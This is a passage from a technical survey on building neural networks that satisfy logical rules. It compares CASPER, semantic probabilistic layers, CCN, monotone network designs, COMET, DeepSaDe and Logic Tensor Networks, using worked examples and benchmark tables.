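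CASPER replaces B's scores with nearby ones that make 3 the top choice by a small margin ε. It measures distance by summing the squared changes. The scores for 3, 2 and 1 are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With ε = 0.01, the new score for 3 is

(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.405

The score for 2 becomes 0.405 − 0.01 = 0.395, and the score for 1 stays at 0.2. (Konathala and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about colours.) Finally, C must differ from 1 and 3, so the layer ranks 2 highest. The result is 1, 3, 2.

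To save time, CASPER approximates the nearest scores. Suppose the only allowed value scores 0.1 and the others score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15. Ignoring the margin, the exact solution moves both 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.3 and leaves the other two unchanged. CASPER averages the allowed value with every value that scores higher, which gives 0.25 for all four. This avoids sorting the scores, and Konathala and colleagues prove that it never changes which value scores highest.

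The CASPER paper also proves that when several values are allowed, the layer always picks the one with the highest original score. A program that went through the outputs in order and took the best-scoring allowed value each time would therefore make the same final choices. The adjusted scores matter mainly in training, because they let error signals pass through the layer to the network.

Some of those signals get lost. In the example, the new scores for 3 and 2 depend only on the sum of the old ones. If the network raised 0.3 to 0.35 and lowered 0.5 to 0.45, the layer's output would be the same, so training would not favor either pair of scores. Konathala and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the distance between the scores before and after correction.

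Choosing one output at a time can miss a better combination. If the scores are independent probabilities, the result 1, 3, 2 has probability 0.4 · 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.036. The combination 3, 2, 1 also satisfies the rules, but it has probability 0.105 and changes only one of the network's top choices instead of two. CASPER would have found this combination if it had processed B before A.

A solver can instead search for the valid output that requires the fewest changes to the prediction. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, found that this exact repair outperforms heuristic correction layers that gradients can pass through. However, it requires solving an optimization problem for each output that breaks a rule.

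### What the theorem covers and what compilation costs

The correctness theorem covers any finite, satisfiable set of signed clauses. For every network, input and order of outputs, CASPER's top choices satisfy all the clauses, provided ε is small enough. The proof relies on the derived clauses, which ensure that whenever the earlier outputs satisfy them, at least one value remains for the next output. Compilation detects rules that contradict each other.

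The theorem does not promise that compilation will finish in a reasonable time. For r clauses and n outputs with at most k values each, compilation takes time of order

(r + n) · kʷ⁺¹

where w is the conflict width. To find w, draw a line between any two outputs that share a clause. Then go through the outputs from last to first, and at each one connect all its earlier neighbours to one another. The conflict width is the largest number of earlier neighbours that any output has. It therefore depends on the chosen order as well as on the rules.

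If each output shares clauses only with the one before it and the one after it, the width in that order is 1, and compilation stays manageable even for hundreds of outputs. In a single Sudoku row, every cell shares clauses with the other eight, so the width is 8 and kʷ⁺¹ is 9⁹, about 387 million. On a full board, every cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so the last cell has 20 earlier neighbours in any order, and kʷ⁺¹ is at least 9²¹, or about 10²⁰. Compiling a set of rules also shows whether they can be satisfied, so no program can compile every set in polynomial time unless P = NP.

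### Other layers that guarantee the rules

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, consider all outputs jointly. Their layer sets the probability of every invalid combination to zero and rescales the rest. Four combinations satisfy the rules of the miniature puzzle:

| A, B, C | Original probability | Rescaled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.036 | 17% |
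| 2, 3, 1 | 0.045 | 22% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.021 | 10% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.105 | 51% |

The most probable valid combination is 3, 2, 1, which CASPER missed with the order A, B, C. The layer can also learn correlations between outputs instead of treating the scores as independent.

Listing every combination is impossible for large problems, so Ahmed and colleagues compile the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the total probability of the valid combinations, a task known as weighted model counting. The circuit computes repeated parts of the problem only once, but in the worst case its size is still exponential in the size of the constraint.

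CCN, which Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021) present in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, is simpler and accepts fewer kinds of rule. It assigns labels to one data point at a time. Suppose the rule is that every image of the stomach shows the gastrointestinal system, and that "stomach" scores 0.3 and "gastrointestinal system" scores 0.1. CCN's layer raises the second score to 0.3, the larger of the two, so no threshold can select the first label without the second.

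CCN also accepts rules with "not", such as "if the image shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part, it shows the lower part". It repairs predictions only by adding labels, and no label may depend on its own absence through a chain of rules. For example, CCN does not allow "if not left, then right" and "if not right, then left" together. Adding either label would satisfy both rules, so there is no unique smallest repair. With this restriction, the time to find the repair grows linearly with the number of rules.

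Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz also adapt the training loss to the layer. Suppose the image shows another part of the gastrointestinal system, so "stomach" is wrong. After the correction, the score for "gastrointestinal system" comes entirely from "stomach", so ordinary training would raise the "stomach" score. Training with their loss instead lowers that score and raises the one for "gastrointestinal system".

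Ahmed and colleagues compared their probabilistic layer with an earlier version of CCN on 12 classification datasets. Both methods always satisfied the rules, but the probabilistic layer predicted the exact set of labels significantly more often on 11 of the datasets. The largest gain was on a dataset of microalgae images, from 48.2% to 58.7%.

CCN+, a later version from 2024, is one of the systems Konathala and colleagues compare with CASPER. It uses a separate yes-or-no variable for each possible value of an output. On a map with 900 squares, a single step of a route can need several hundred of these variables.

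### Finding routes on Warcraft maps

The first experiment again involves finding the path with the lowest total weight between opposite corners of a terrain image. The maps come from the game *Warcraft II*, and each square has a weight, from 0.8 for grass to 9.2 for water. The researchers trained on 10,000 maps and tested on 1,000, with grids of 12×12 and 30×30 squares.

If the rules describe the path through local conditions on neighbouring squares, the conflict width grows with the side of the grid and compilation becomes intractable. Konathala and colleagues instead describe a walk, in which output Xᵢ is the square occupied at step i. For each square u, one clause says that a walk at u must move to a neighbouring square:

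(every square except u) : Xᵢ ∨ (neighbours of u) : Xᵢ₊₁

The goal square is an exception, since a walk stays there after reaching it. Each clause links only two consecutive steps, so the conflict width is 1. A walk may visit a square twice, but a program can cut out the loop afterwards. For example, on a 3×3 grid with squares numbered 0 to 8, the walk 0, 1, 4, 3, 0, 3, 6, 7, 8 becomes 0, 3, 6, 7, 8.

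For each step, the researchers also removed the squares that the walk could not have reached by then and those from which it could not reach the goal in time. This reduced compilation time on the large grid from 32.1 hours to about 16 minutes. They write that CASPER needs no problem-specific engineering beyond specifying the constraints, but on this task the specification itself took a lot of that work.

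The table gives the percentage of test maps on which each method predicted a valid path and the percentage on which it predicted a lowest-cost path. CTSketch and DeepSoftLog use the rules approximately during training. A dash means the method exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example.

| Method | 12×12 valid | 12×12 cheapest | 30×30 valid | 30×30 cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
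| CTSketch | 62.8 | 60.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3 | 65.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | – | – | – | – |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | – | – |
| CASPER | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |
| CASPER added after training | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER removed after training | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

The last two rows show that the improvement depends on keeping the layer after training. When the researchers trained a network with CASPER and then removed the layer, only 9.4% of its paths on the large maps were valid, and its result on the small maps was slightly worse than the plain network's. Training with the layer had barely taught the network the rules, so an engineer who removes the layer to save time loses almost all of the benefit.

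Adding the layer to a network trained without it worked nearly as well as using it during training too. The differences of 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points are within the variation between runs. CASPER can therefore correct an existing network without retraining. The penalty on the size of the corrections also made little difference, raising the share of optimal paths by 1.2 points on small maps and 1.1 on large ones.

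Only 12.1% of CASPER's paths on the large maps had the lowest possible cost, but 40.5% had a cost within 10% of the minimum. The main obstacle seems to be the network's inaccurate estimates of which squares are on the path. In a variant that predicted each step separately, the researchers replaced the one-pass correction with an exact search among paths that move only right or down. Using the same network scores, the search found the lowest-cost path on just 6.3% of the maps. They conclude that the network finds roughly the right corridor but cannot rank neighbouring corridors accurately.

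An established alternative for this task is to have a network predict the cost of each square and then run a shortest-path algorithm, which always returns a valid path. Konathala and colleagues call this a strong method but exclude it because they want to test networks that predict the path directly. CASPER is more useful when no such algorithm exists for the rules being enforced.

The Semantic Probabilistic Layer's time-out on small maps may be due to the encoding as much as the method. Konathala and colleagues ran the layer on the walk encoding, which allows up to 143 moves. In their own experiment on 12×12 maps, Ahmed and colleagues allowed only paths of length below 29, the limit they found in their training data. They obtained 100% valid paths, and 78.2% matched the correct path exactly. CASPER matched 73.9% exactly, although the setups differ. Ahmed and colleagues report no results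 for 30×30 maps.

### Adding up to 1,024 handwritten digits

In the second experiment, the network reads n images of handwritten digits and predicts the digits and their total. The rule is that the total must equal the sum of the predicted digits. The table gives accuracy as the percentage of predictions with the correct total.

| Method | 2 digits | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
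| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | 96.7 | – | – | – | – |
| CCN+ | 97.4 | – | – | – | – |
| CTSketch | 95.0 | 82.4 | 51.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| CASPER | 95.9 | 84.5 | 52.9 | 11.8 | 2.4 |

CASPER is the only method with a general guarantee that could handle more than two digits. At 1,024 digits, it took four minutes per pass through the training data, while a version that computed the nearest scores with a standard optimization package timed out. At 256 digits, that version was about 13 times slower than CASPER and no more accurate.

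CASPER scales to 1,024 digits in the sense that it still runs and keeps the total consistent with the digits it predicts, but that total is nearly always wrong. Its lead over CTSketch at this length is within the variation between runs. With an error rate of 0.5% per image, a network would read all 1,024 digits correctly only 0.6% of the time. The totals are right a little more often because errors can cancel out, as when the network reads a 3 as a 4 and an 8 as a 7.

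The guarantee is also easy to obtain for this rule without CASPER. CTSketch and DeepSoftLog use the network to predict only the digits and then add them up, so their totals always agree with their digits. The network used with CASPER predicts the total separately, which creates the inconsistency that CASPER's layer repairs. Without the layer, the total matched the predicted digits in only 4.3% of cases with 16 digits.

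DeepSoftLog did better than CASPER on a related task, in which the network reads two n-digit numbers and must get every digit of their sum right. With n = 100, DeepSoftLog's accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 13.8% for CASPER and 8.5% for CTSketch. The test set at this size has only 50 additions, so DeepSoftLog got about seven more right than CASPER. DeepSoftLog uses a hand-designed rule for carrying digits, which keeps its inference exact on this task. With n = 256, DeepSoftLog timed out and CASPER's accuracy was 0.6%.

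### Sudoku and the 27 groups

The Sudoku experiment uses 10,000 boards with 31 to 42 given digits, all shown as handwritten images. One network reads the given digits, and a second, the board solver, predicts a complete solution. CASPER corrects this prediction. A third network then blanks out the cells it classifies as unreliable, and a logic program written in Prolog fills them in.

After CASPER's correction, 66.0% of the proposed boards matched the correct solution. The figure was 25.2% for CTSketch and 18.9% for A-NeSI, which trains a neural network to approximate the logical reasoning. These two methods use the rules in training but do not correct the proposed boards, so the comparison is largely between corrected and uncorrected output. Much of the difference disappears once the Prolog program has finished:

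| Board solver | Method | Correct before Prolog | Correct after Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | A-NeSI | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| Small neural network | CTSketch | 25.2% | 81.0% |
| Small neural network | CASPER | 66.0% | 84.7% |
| Fine-tuned language model | A-NeSI | 25.6% | 68.3% |
| Fine-tuned language model | CTSketch | 25.4% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned language model | CASPER | 65.3% | 81.8% |

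CASPER does not guarantee that the proposed board is valid as a whole. Compiling all the Sudoku rules together is intractable, so Konathala and colleagues enforce the rule against repeated digits separately on each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Every cell belongs to one of each, so correcting one group can break another. Suppose a row contains two 7s and the layer changes one of them to a 4. If that cell's column already contains a 4, the change fixes the row but puts two 4s in the column. Correcting the column may then make the row invalid again.

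The correctness theorem applies to each group's rules separately, so it does not imply that all 27 groups are valid at once. The paper gives no other guarantee for the full board, and its Sudoku results report accuracy, not the share of valid boards. The strict guarantee therefore holds only for the routes and the sums, where the researchers could compile all the rules together.

If a network read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, the board would be wrong, but no row, column or box would gain a repeated digit. Training on the Sudoku rules alone would not rule out this swap, but training on correctly labelled digits would. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines this kind of problem, in which the constraints allow several ways of matching inputs to labels. Konathala and colleagues warn that such errors may go unnoticed because every output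 looks valid, and that the layer enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one.

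## Relations between every pair of possible inputs: monotone networks

CASPER can only relate outputs that a network predicts together. A credit model scores applicants one at a time, sometimes years apart, yet a higher income should never lower the score. As a first-order rule, this is

∀x ∀y (x ≤ y → f(x) ≤ f(y))

Here x ≤ y means that y's income is at least as high as x's and the two applicants are otherwise identical. A function f that satisfies the rule is monotone in income. The rule relates two applicants, so a layer that corrects one score at a time cannot enforce it, and it covers infinitely many pairs, so grounding cannot enforce it either. But restricting a network's weights can guarantee the rule for all pairs without comparing any applicants.

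### A proof that covers every pair

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If no weight is negative and no activation function ever decreases, the network is monotone. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace this technique back about 30 years.

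Consider a network with two neurons that computes a score from income x, in tens of thousands of dollars:

h₁ = max(0, x − 2)
h₂ = max(0, x − 5)
f(x) = 40 + 6h₁ + 2h₂

An income of $40,000 gives a score of 52, and $70,000 gives 74. In general, if x ≤ y, subtracting 2 or 5 from both preserves their order, and so does applying ReLU. Multiplying the results by 6 and 2 and adding them also preserves the order, so f(x) ≤ f(y). By the same argument, each further layer preserves order too. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives the full proof by induction over layers.

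Negative weights can break the rule. If the weight on h₂ is −8 instead of 2, the score falls from 58 at $50,000 to 54 at $70,000. With a weight of −2, the score still never falls, but it rises more slowly above $50,000. Non-negative weights are therefore sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, and requiring them excludes some useful networks.

Features that should lower the score, such as debt, get non-positive weights in the first layer. Features without a rule can have any weights there. Runje and Shankaranarayana replace each restricted weight w with |w| or −|w|, so ordinary training still works. The guarantee depends only on the signs of the weights, so it holds even if the training data is noisy, and for applicants unlike any in the data.

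### Scores that level off

In the first version of the example, each extra $10,000 adds 0 points at low incomes, then 6, then 8. With ReLU and non-negative weights, this slope cannot decrease as income rises, so the network can represent only convex functions and cannot represent a score that levels off at high incomes. Runje and Shankaranarayana illustrate this with x³ between −1 and 1, which is not convex for negative x. Increasing the number of neurons from 2 to 32 barely improved the fit.

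Bounded activations, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, avoid this limit. However, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that these activations make training harder and keep the output within a fixed range, so the network cannot continue a trend beyond its training data.

Runje and Shankaranarayana instead use three activations in each layer: ReLU, its mirror image min(0, z) and a bounded function built from ReLU. The mirror image allows a score to level off without negative weights. For example, in

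f(x) = 50 + 4 max(0, x − 2) + 2 min(0, x − 5)

each extra $10,000 adds 2 points at first, then 6, then 4. They prove that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a closed, bounded region, with at most as many layers as there are inputs.

Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough for any number of inputs, and that alternating ReLU with its mirror image removes the need for the bounded function. Their own design removes the restriction on weights, so they can take either sign during training. A positive weight w contributes w · max(0, z), and a negative one contributes w · max(0, −z). With w = −3, the contribution is −3 · max(0, −z), which equals 3 · min(0, z) and also never falls as z rises. The sign of the weight determines which way the curve bends.

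Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start from a network g whose output changes by at most λ for each unit of change in an input. They then add λ times each monotone input:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotone inputs)

If income rises by 3 units, g can fall by at most 3λ, but the added term rises by 3λ, so f cannot fall. The weights can have either sign, but their overall size must stay within a limit. The slope of f cannot exceed 2λ, so setting λ too low rules out steep functions.

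LHCb, a particle physics experiment at CERN, uses this design to decide in real time which collisions to record. Its physicists look for particles that travel a measurable distance before decaying, so a longer distance should never lower a candidate's score. An unconstrained network rejected some candidates that had traveled very far. The monotone network accepted long-lived particles at a nearly uniform rate but detected a few percent fewer particles overall.

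*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) extends the guarantee to networks in which each connection has a learned curve instead of a single weight. Each coefficient of a curve equals the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive, so the curve always increases. The paper also proves that a monotone network needs at most twice as many output features as an unrestricted one to separate a dataset into the same groups. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

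### Accuracy on shared datasets

The table compares these designs on five datasets. The models predict whether defendants will reoffend within two years in COMPAS, the number of comments on a post in Blog Feedback, and the fuel economy of cars in Auto MPG. The first three columns give accuracy in percent, and the last two give prediction error, where lower is better. The last row comes from Krasnov and colleagues, and the other rows come from Sartor and colleagues.

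| Design | COMPAS | Loan default | Heart disease | Blog Feedback | Auto MPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2 | 65.3 | 89 | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Nolte and colleagues | 69.3 | 65.4 | 90 | 0.160 | 7.58 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 0.149 | 7.34 |
| Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6 | 65.5 | 90 | 0.154 | 6.7 |

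On COMPAS and loan default, the accuracies of all five designs are within half a percentage point of one another. Implementation and tuning can change accuracy by more than that. For a plain network with non-negative weights, Runje and Shankaranarayana list an accuracy of 67.3% on COMPAS, two percentage points below the figure in the first row. They also average only the best five of ten runs for their own method. The clearest improvement over the sigmoid network is on Auto MPG, but that dataset has only 398 cars, and the 6.7 in the last row has a standard deviation of 4.2.

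These tasks do not require large networks. Nolte and colleagues obtained their COMPAS result with 37 parameters.

### Searching for violating pairs

Another approach keeps the architecture unchanged and searches the trained network for violations. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) translates a trained ReLU network into formulas and uses an SMT solver to search for counterexamples, which are inputs x ≤ y with f(x) > f(y). Ordinary training left many of them. On Auto MPG, where fuel economy should fall as weight, engine displacement or horsepower rises, up to half of the data points had a counterexample.

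Their system, COMET, can repair any ReLU network at prediction time. For an input x, the solver finds the highest output at x or at any input below x, and COMET returns that value. In the credit example with a weight of −8, the network gives 54 at $70,000, but COMET returns 58, the score at $50,000. Raising x only adds candidates to the search, so the maximum cannot fall, and the repaired function is therefore monotone whatever the original network computes.

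Each prediction needs a solver call, which added a few seconds in tests and took longer for larger networks. Searching all pairs of inputs for the worst violation is much slower and took 48 minutes for a single feature.

COMET can also add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain the network. This reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62% on average but did not always eliminate them, so retraining alone does not guarantee monotonicity. Using both steps lowered the error on Auto MPG from 9.33 for the ordinary network to 8.81. On Boston house prices, with a rule that prices fall as crime rises, it lowered the error from 14.37 to 11.07. Enforcing a true rule can therefore improve accuracy, because it keeps the network from fitting noise.

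A network that passes a complete check before deployment needs no solver afterwards. Nolte and colleagues describe a method by Liu and colleagues that increases a penalty and retrains until a solver certifies the network as monotone. *SMiLE* (2025) describes a similar loop for monotonicity, fairness and robustness. The loop returns a proven upper bound on the size of any violation, so the rule holds everywhere if the bound is zero, and otherwise the guarantee is only partial.

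Checking a finite sample of inputs is weaker than guaranteeing that a constraint holds for every possible input. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) presents a training method that, in one test, had a lower error than the design of Sartor and colleagues and no violations in ten runs. But violations were checked only on a dense grid, so there could still be some between the grid points.

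Monotonicity can also make other properties easier to verify. A monotone function has its highest value on a box of inputs at the box's upper corner, so evaluating it there gives an upper bound for the whole box. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this idea to prove that a system, such as a traffic network, never reaches an unsafe state. They train a monotone network as a certificate that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and check finitely many boundary conditions. Their largest system had 13,659 state variables. The method requires the system itself to be monotone and every state above an unsafe one to be unsafe too.

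### Solving for the last layer: DeepSaDe

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) guarantees a wider range of rules by having a solver choose some of the weights. The rules have the form "for every input x within given bounds, if x satisfies P, then f(x) satisfies C". For example, a model must deny a loan to anyone with a salary below $5,000 and no credit history.

A MaxSMT solver must satisfy every hard formula it receives and satisfies as many soft formulas as it can. In DeepSaDe, the rule is hard, and the soft formulas require predictions to be close to the correct answers. Encoding a whole network this way would be too difficult for current solvers, so DeepSaDe uses the solver only for the last layer, which is linear. Each training step works as follows:

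1. Starting from the bounds on the inputs, the program calculates bounds on the values that reach the last layer. It also copies any input features that the rule mentions directly to that layer.
2. It tries a few candidate weights for the last layer. If none satisfies the rule for all values within the bounds, the MaxSMT solver searches for weights near the current ones.
3. The program saves the network if it is the best so far on validation data.
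4. Ordinary training adjusts the earlier layers. This may break the rule, so the next step recalculates the bounds and the last layer.

Suppose no credit score may exceed 100 and incomes range from $0 to $100,000. In the two-neuron network, h₁ then lies between 0 and 8 and h₂ between 0 and 5. The highest score within these bounds is 40 + 48 + 10 = 98, so the rule holds. If the weight on h₂ is −2 instead, the bounds give a maximum of 88, at h₁ = 8 and h₂ = 0. No income produces that combination, and the true maximum is 78. Because the bounds include every combination that an income can produce and some that none can, DeepSaDe will never accept a network that breaks the rule but may reject one that obeys it.

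Each comparison network was trained with penalties, except the one in the digit task, which had no constraint. DeepSaDe always obeyed the rule, and the second column shows how often the comparison network did.

| Task and rule | Comparison network obeys | Result: DeepSaDe / comparison | Training time: DeepSaDe / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses: the total stays within income, and going out within 5% of it | 93.5% | error 38.4 / 30.5 | 28 hours / 4 minutes |
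| Loans: deny applicants with a low salary and no credit history | 100% | 80.0% / 80.2% correct | 7 minutes / 45 seconds |
| Music: a Beatles song is pop or rock | 99.97% | 80.1% / 82.5% correct | 1.8 hours / 2 minutes |
| Four handwritten digits: the predicted labels sum to more than 10 | 88.0% | 6.6% / 23.9% fully correct | 63 hours / 54 minutes |
| Sushi preferences: the ranking is coherent | 100% | 11.1% / 4.1% fully correct | 4.9 hours / 5 minutes |

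The music task shows that following a rule on nearly all the data does not guarantee following it on other inputs. The penalty-trained network broke the rule on almost none of the songs, but a solver found a violation at a nearby input for 42% of the songs. In the sushi task, a penalty strong enough to eliminate violations on the test data reduced accuracy below DeepSaDe's.

DeepSaDe's guarantee covers only inputs within the stated bounds, which Goyal and colleagues take from the lowest and highest values in the training data. It does not cover an applicant whose income is higher than any in that data.

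These rules also concern one input at a time. Extending them directly to pairs would fail because the bounds do not record which hidden values belong to which input. The solver would have to allow for every combination of hidden values for x and y within the bounds, including different values for each even if x and y were the same applicant. It could then guarantee f(x) ≤ f(y) only by giving the hidden neurons zero weight, which would leave a linear function of the copied features.

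### Similar people, similar scores

Individual fairness is another rule about pairs. It requires similar people to receive similar scores:

∀x ∀y |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different people x and y are, and L limits how quickly scores may change with that difference. If d is an ordinary distance between feature values, f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L. This also makes f robust, since a small change to an input can change the output only slightly.

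Like monotonicity, a Lipschitz bound carries over from layer to layer. If one layer can at most double a difference and the next can at most triple it, together they can at most multiply it by six. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) shows that when functions are summed, their bounds add. In the credit example, h₁ contributes at most 6 points per $10,000 and h₂ at most 2, so L = 8 is a valid bound. Limiting the size of the weights therefore guarantees the rule for every pair. Nolte and colleagues use this kind of bound for g, so their monotone networks are Lipschitz too.

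Choosing d is the difficult part for fairness. If d is zero for two people who differ only in gender, the network must give them the same score, which a designer can ensure by removing gender from the inputs. But another feature, such as occupation, may be closely correlated with gender, and d may count people with different occupations as dissimilar. Scores could then differ substantially between men and women without breaking the rule. The guarantee also applies only to scores, so if the cutoff is 60, applicants who score 59.9 and 60.1 get opposite decisions.

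Such choices are still necessary when a model is monotone. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that a monotone model can reinforce the same biases as the model it came from.

### Why there is no general recipe

Several rules about pairs have a known form of function that guarantees them:

| Rule | Form that guarantees it |
|---|---|
| A higher income never lowers the score | Non-negative weights with increasing activations, or a Lipschitz network plus a linear term |
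| Similar inputs get similar scores | Layers with limited weights |
| f(x, y) = f(y, x), as when judging whether two sentences contradict each other | (g(x, y) + g(y, x)) / 2, for any network g |
| Different numbers get different identifiers | A strictly increasing function |

Each form relies on a fact specific to its rule. Monotonicity works well with neural networks because stacking monotone layers gives a monotone network, but many other properties are not preserved by stacking. For example, g(x) = x² − 1 is convex, but applying it twice gives (x² − 1)² − 1, which has two separate minima and so is not convex. To guarantee convexity, a designer needs a further condition that the formula for convexity does not supply, such as requiring every layer after the first to be increasing as well as convex.

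No procedure can take every first-order formula and either build a function that satisfies it or correctly report that none exists. Such a procedure would determine whether any formula is satisfiable, which is undecidable in first-order logic. For an arbitrary formula, designers can still use a training penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy the formula.

Solvers can help with more limited languages. Given enough time, a solver can decide whether a given ReLU network satisfies a rule in linear arithmetic, even when the rule compares two inputs. But it must check each trained network separately, and the check can become too slow for large networks.

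## Full first-order logic as a training loss: Logic Tensor Networks

A training penalty can be built from any first-order formula if truth comes in degrees. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, Serafini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system. Its rules can use "for all", "there exists", functions, and relations between any number of objects, but every rule is a soft constraint.

### From a formula to a number

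The system translates each part of a formula into a calculation:

- An object is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. For people or places without known features, training can find suitable numbers.
- A predicate such as Smokes is a neural network that takes an object and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A relation such as Friends takes two objects.
- A function is a network that outputs other numbers, such as the price of a house.
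- The connectives are arithmetic: ¬a is 1 − a, a ∧ b is ab, a ∨ b is a + b − ab, and a → b is 1 − a + ab.
- The quantifiers are averages over a finite list of objects, usually the current batch of training data.

For degrees of truth a₁, …, aₙ, the averages are

"for all": 1 − (((1 − a₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − aₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

"there exists": ((a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, "for all" and "there exists" both equal the ordinary mean of the truth degrees. As p increases, "for all" approaches the lowest degree and "there exists" the highest. The system combines the degrees of all formulas into one number, and training minimizes 1 minus that number. Labelled examples are also included as formulas, such as "this image shows a nine".

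Take the rule that all friends of smokers smoke:

∀x ∀y (Smokes(x) ∧ Friends(x, y) → Smokes(y))

Suppose the networks give Smokes a degree of 0.9 for both Ann and Ben, and 0.1 for Cal. Friends has a degree of 0.9 between Ann and Ben and between Ann and Cal, in both directions, and 0 for all other pairs.

| x, y | Smokes(x) ∧ Friends(x, y) | Smokes(y) | Whole implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Cal | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
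| Ann, Ben | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.919 |
| Ben, Ann | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.919 |
| Cal, Ann | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.991 |
| Each of the other five pairs | 0 | any | 1 |

The mean of the nine degrees is 0.90. The rule's degree is 0.75 with p = 2 and 0.49 with p = 6.

### Why a high degree of truth is no guarantee

If we count every degree above 0.5 as true, then Ann smokes, Cal is her friend, and Cal does not smoke. The rule is therefore false, even though its degree of truth is 0.90. In a larger group, a single exception lowers the degree even less. Among 100 people there are 10,000 pairs, and if one pair breaks the rule completely while the others obey it, the degree is 0.9999 with p = 1 and 0.99 with p = 2.

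A higher p gives exceptions more weight but makes training harder. Badreddine and colleagues advise against focusing on outliers in training, because the network then generalizes poorly and tends to get stuck. For "there exists", a low p can give a true formula a low degree. If a nation has ten cities and the network assigns 1 to the capital and 0 to the others, "some city is the capital" has a degree of only 0.1 with p = 1. With p = 6 the degree is 0.68, but a high p at the start favors whichever city the untrained network happens to score highest. The researchers therefore raise p from 1 to 6 during training.

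Quantifiers also range over only the current batch, not the whole domain. For example, suppose no two records may share an identifier, and 10,000 records are split into batches of 64. In one pass through the data, any given pair has about a 0.6% chance of landing in the same batch, so training rarely compares the two records that clash. With "there exists", a batch can push training toward a wrong answer. If the batch contains France but not Paris, training on the rule that every nation has a capital raises some other city's score as the capital of France.

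Some formulas that are always true in ordinary logic are not fully true here. If A has a degree of truth of 0.5, "A or not A" has a degree of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Training on this formula would push A towards 0 or 1, even though the formula contains no information about A.

Rules can also conflict with the data. Badreddine and colleagues trained their system on facts about 14 people, together with the smoking rule and several others. Five of the 12 recorded friendships join a smoker and a non-smoker, which contradicts the rule. The trained system partly ignored the rule, because following it would have lowered the combined degree of truth. Partly ignoring a rule of thumb about smoking is reasonable, but partly ignoring a safety requirement is not. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025), d'Avila Garcez, who also worked on Logic Tensor Networks, and Odense write that networks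 trained on rules like this often do not encode them exactly, especially when the rules conflict with the data.

As with Sudoku, a network can also satisfy a rule perfectly by misreading its inputs. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns only from the rule that the first two of three digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

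As with other training penalties, nothing checks the outputs after training, although a user can compute a formula's degree of truth on new data. In the Warcraft experiment with CASPER, training alone left most paths on the large maps invalid. Badreddine and colleagues suggest testing whether a conclusion follows from the rules by searching for network weights that satisfy the rules but not the conclusion. Finding such weights shows that the conclusion does not follow, but a search that finds none may have missed them, because it adjusts the weights gradually, as training does.

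### Learning digits from their sums

A network can still learn a lot from rules. In one experiment, Badreddine and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits without labels for individual images. Each example consisted of two images and the sum of their digits. The rule was that for every example with sum n, there exist digits d₁ and d₂ such that d₁ + d₂ = n, the first image shows d₁, and the second shows d₂. A harder version used two-digit numbers, with four images per example.

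The comparison network predicted the sum directly, as one of 19 classes, or 199 in the harder version. DeepProbLog, another neurosymbolic system, computes the exact probability of each sum from a neural network's digit probabilities. The table shows the percentage of correct sums on test data.

| Method | One digit, 30,000 examples | One digit, 3,000 | Two digits, 15,000 | Two digits, 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
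| Network without rules | 95.95 | 70.59 | 47.19 | 2.07 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.04 | 93.49 | 95.37 | 88.21 |
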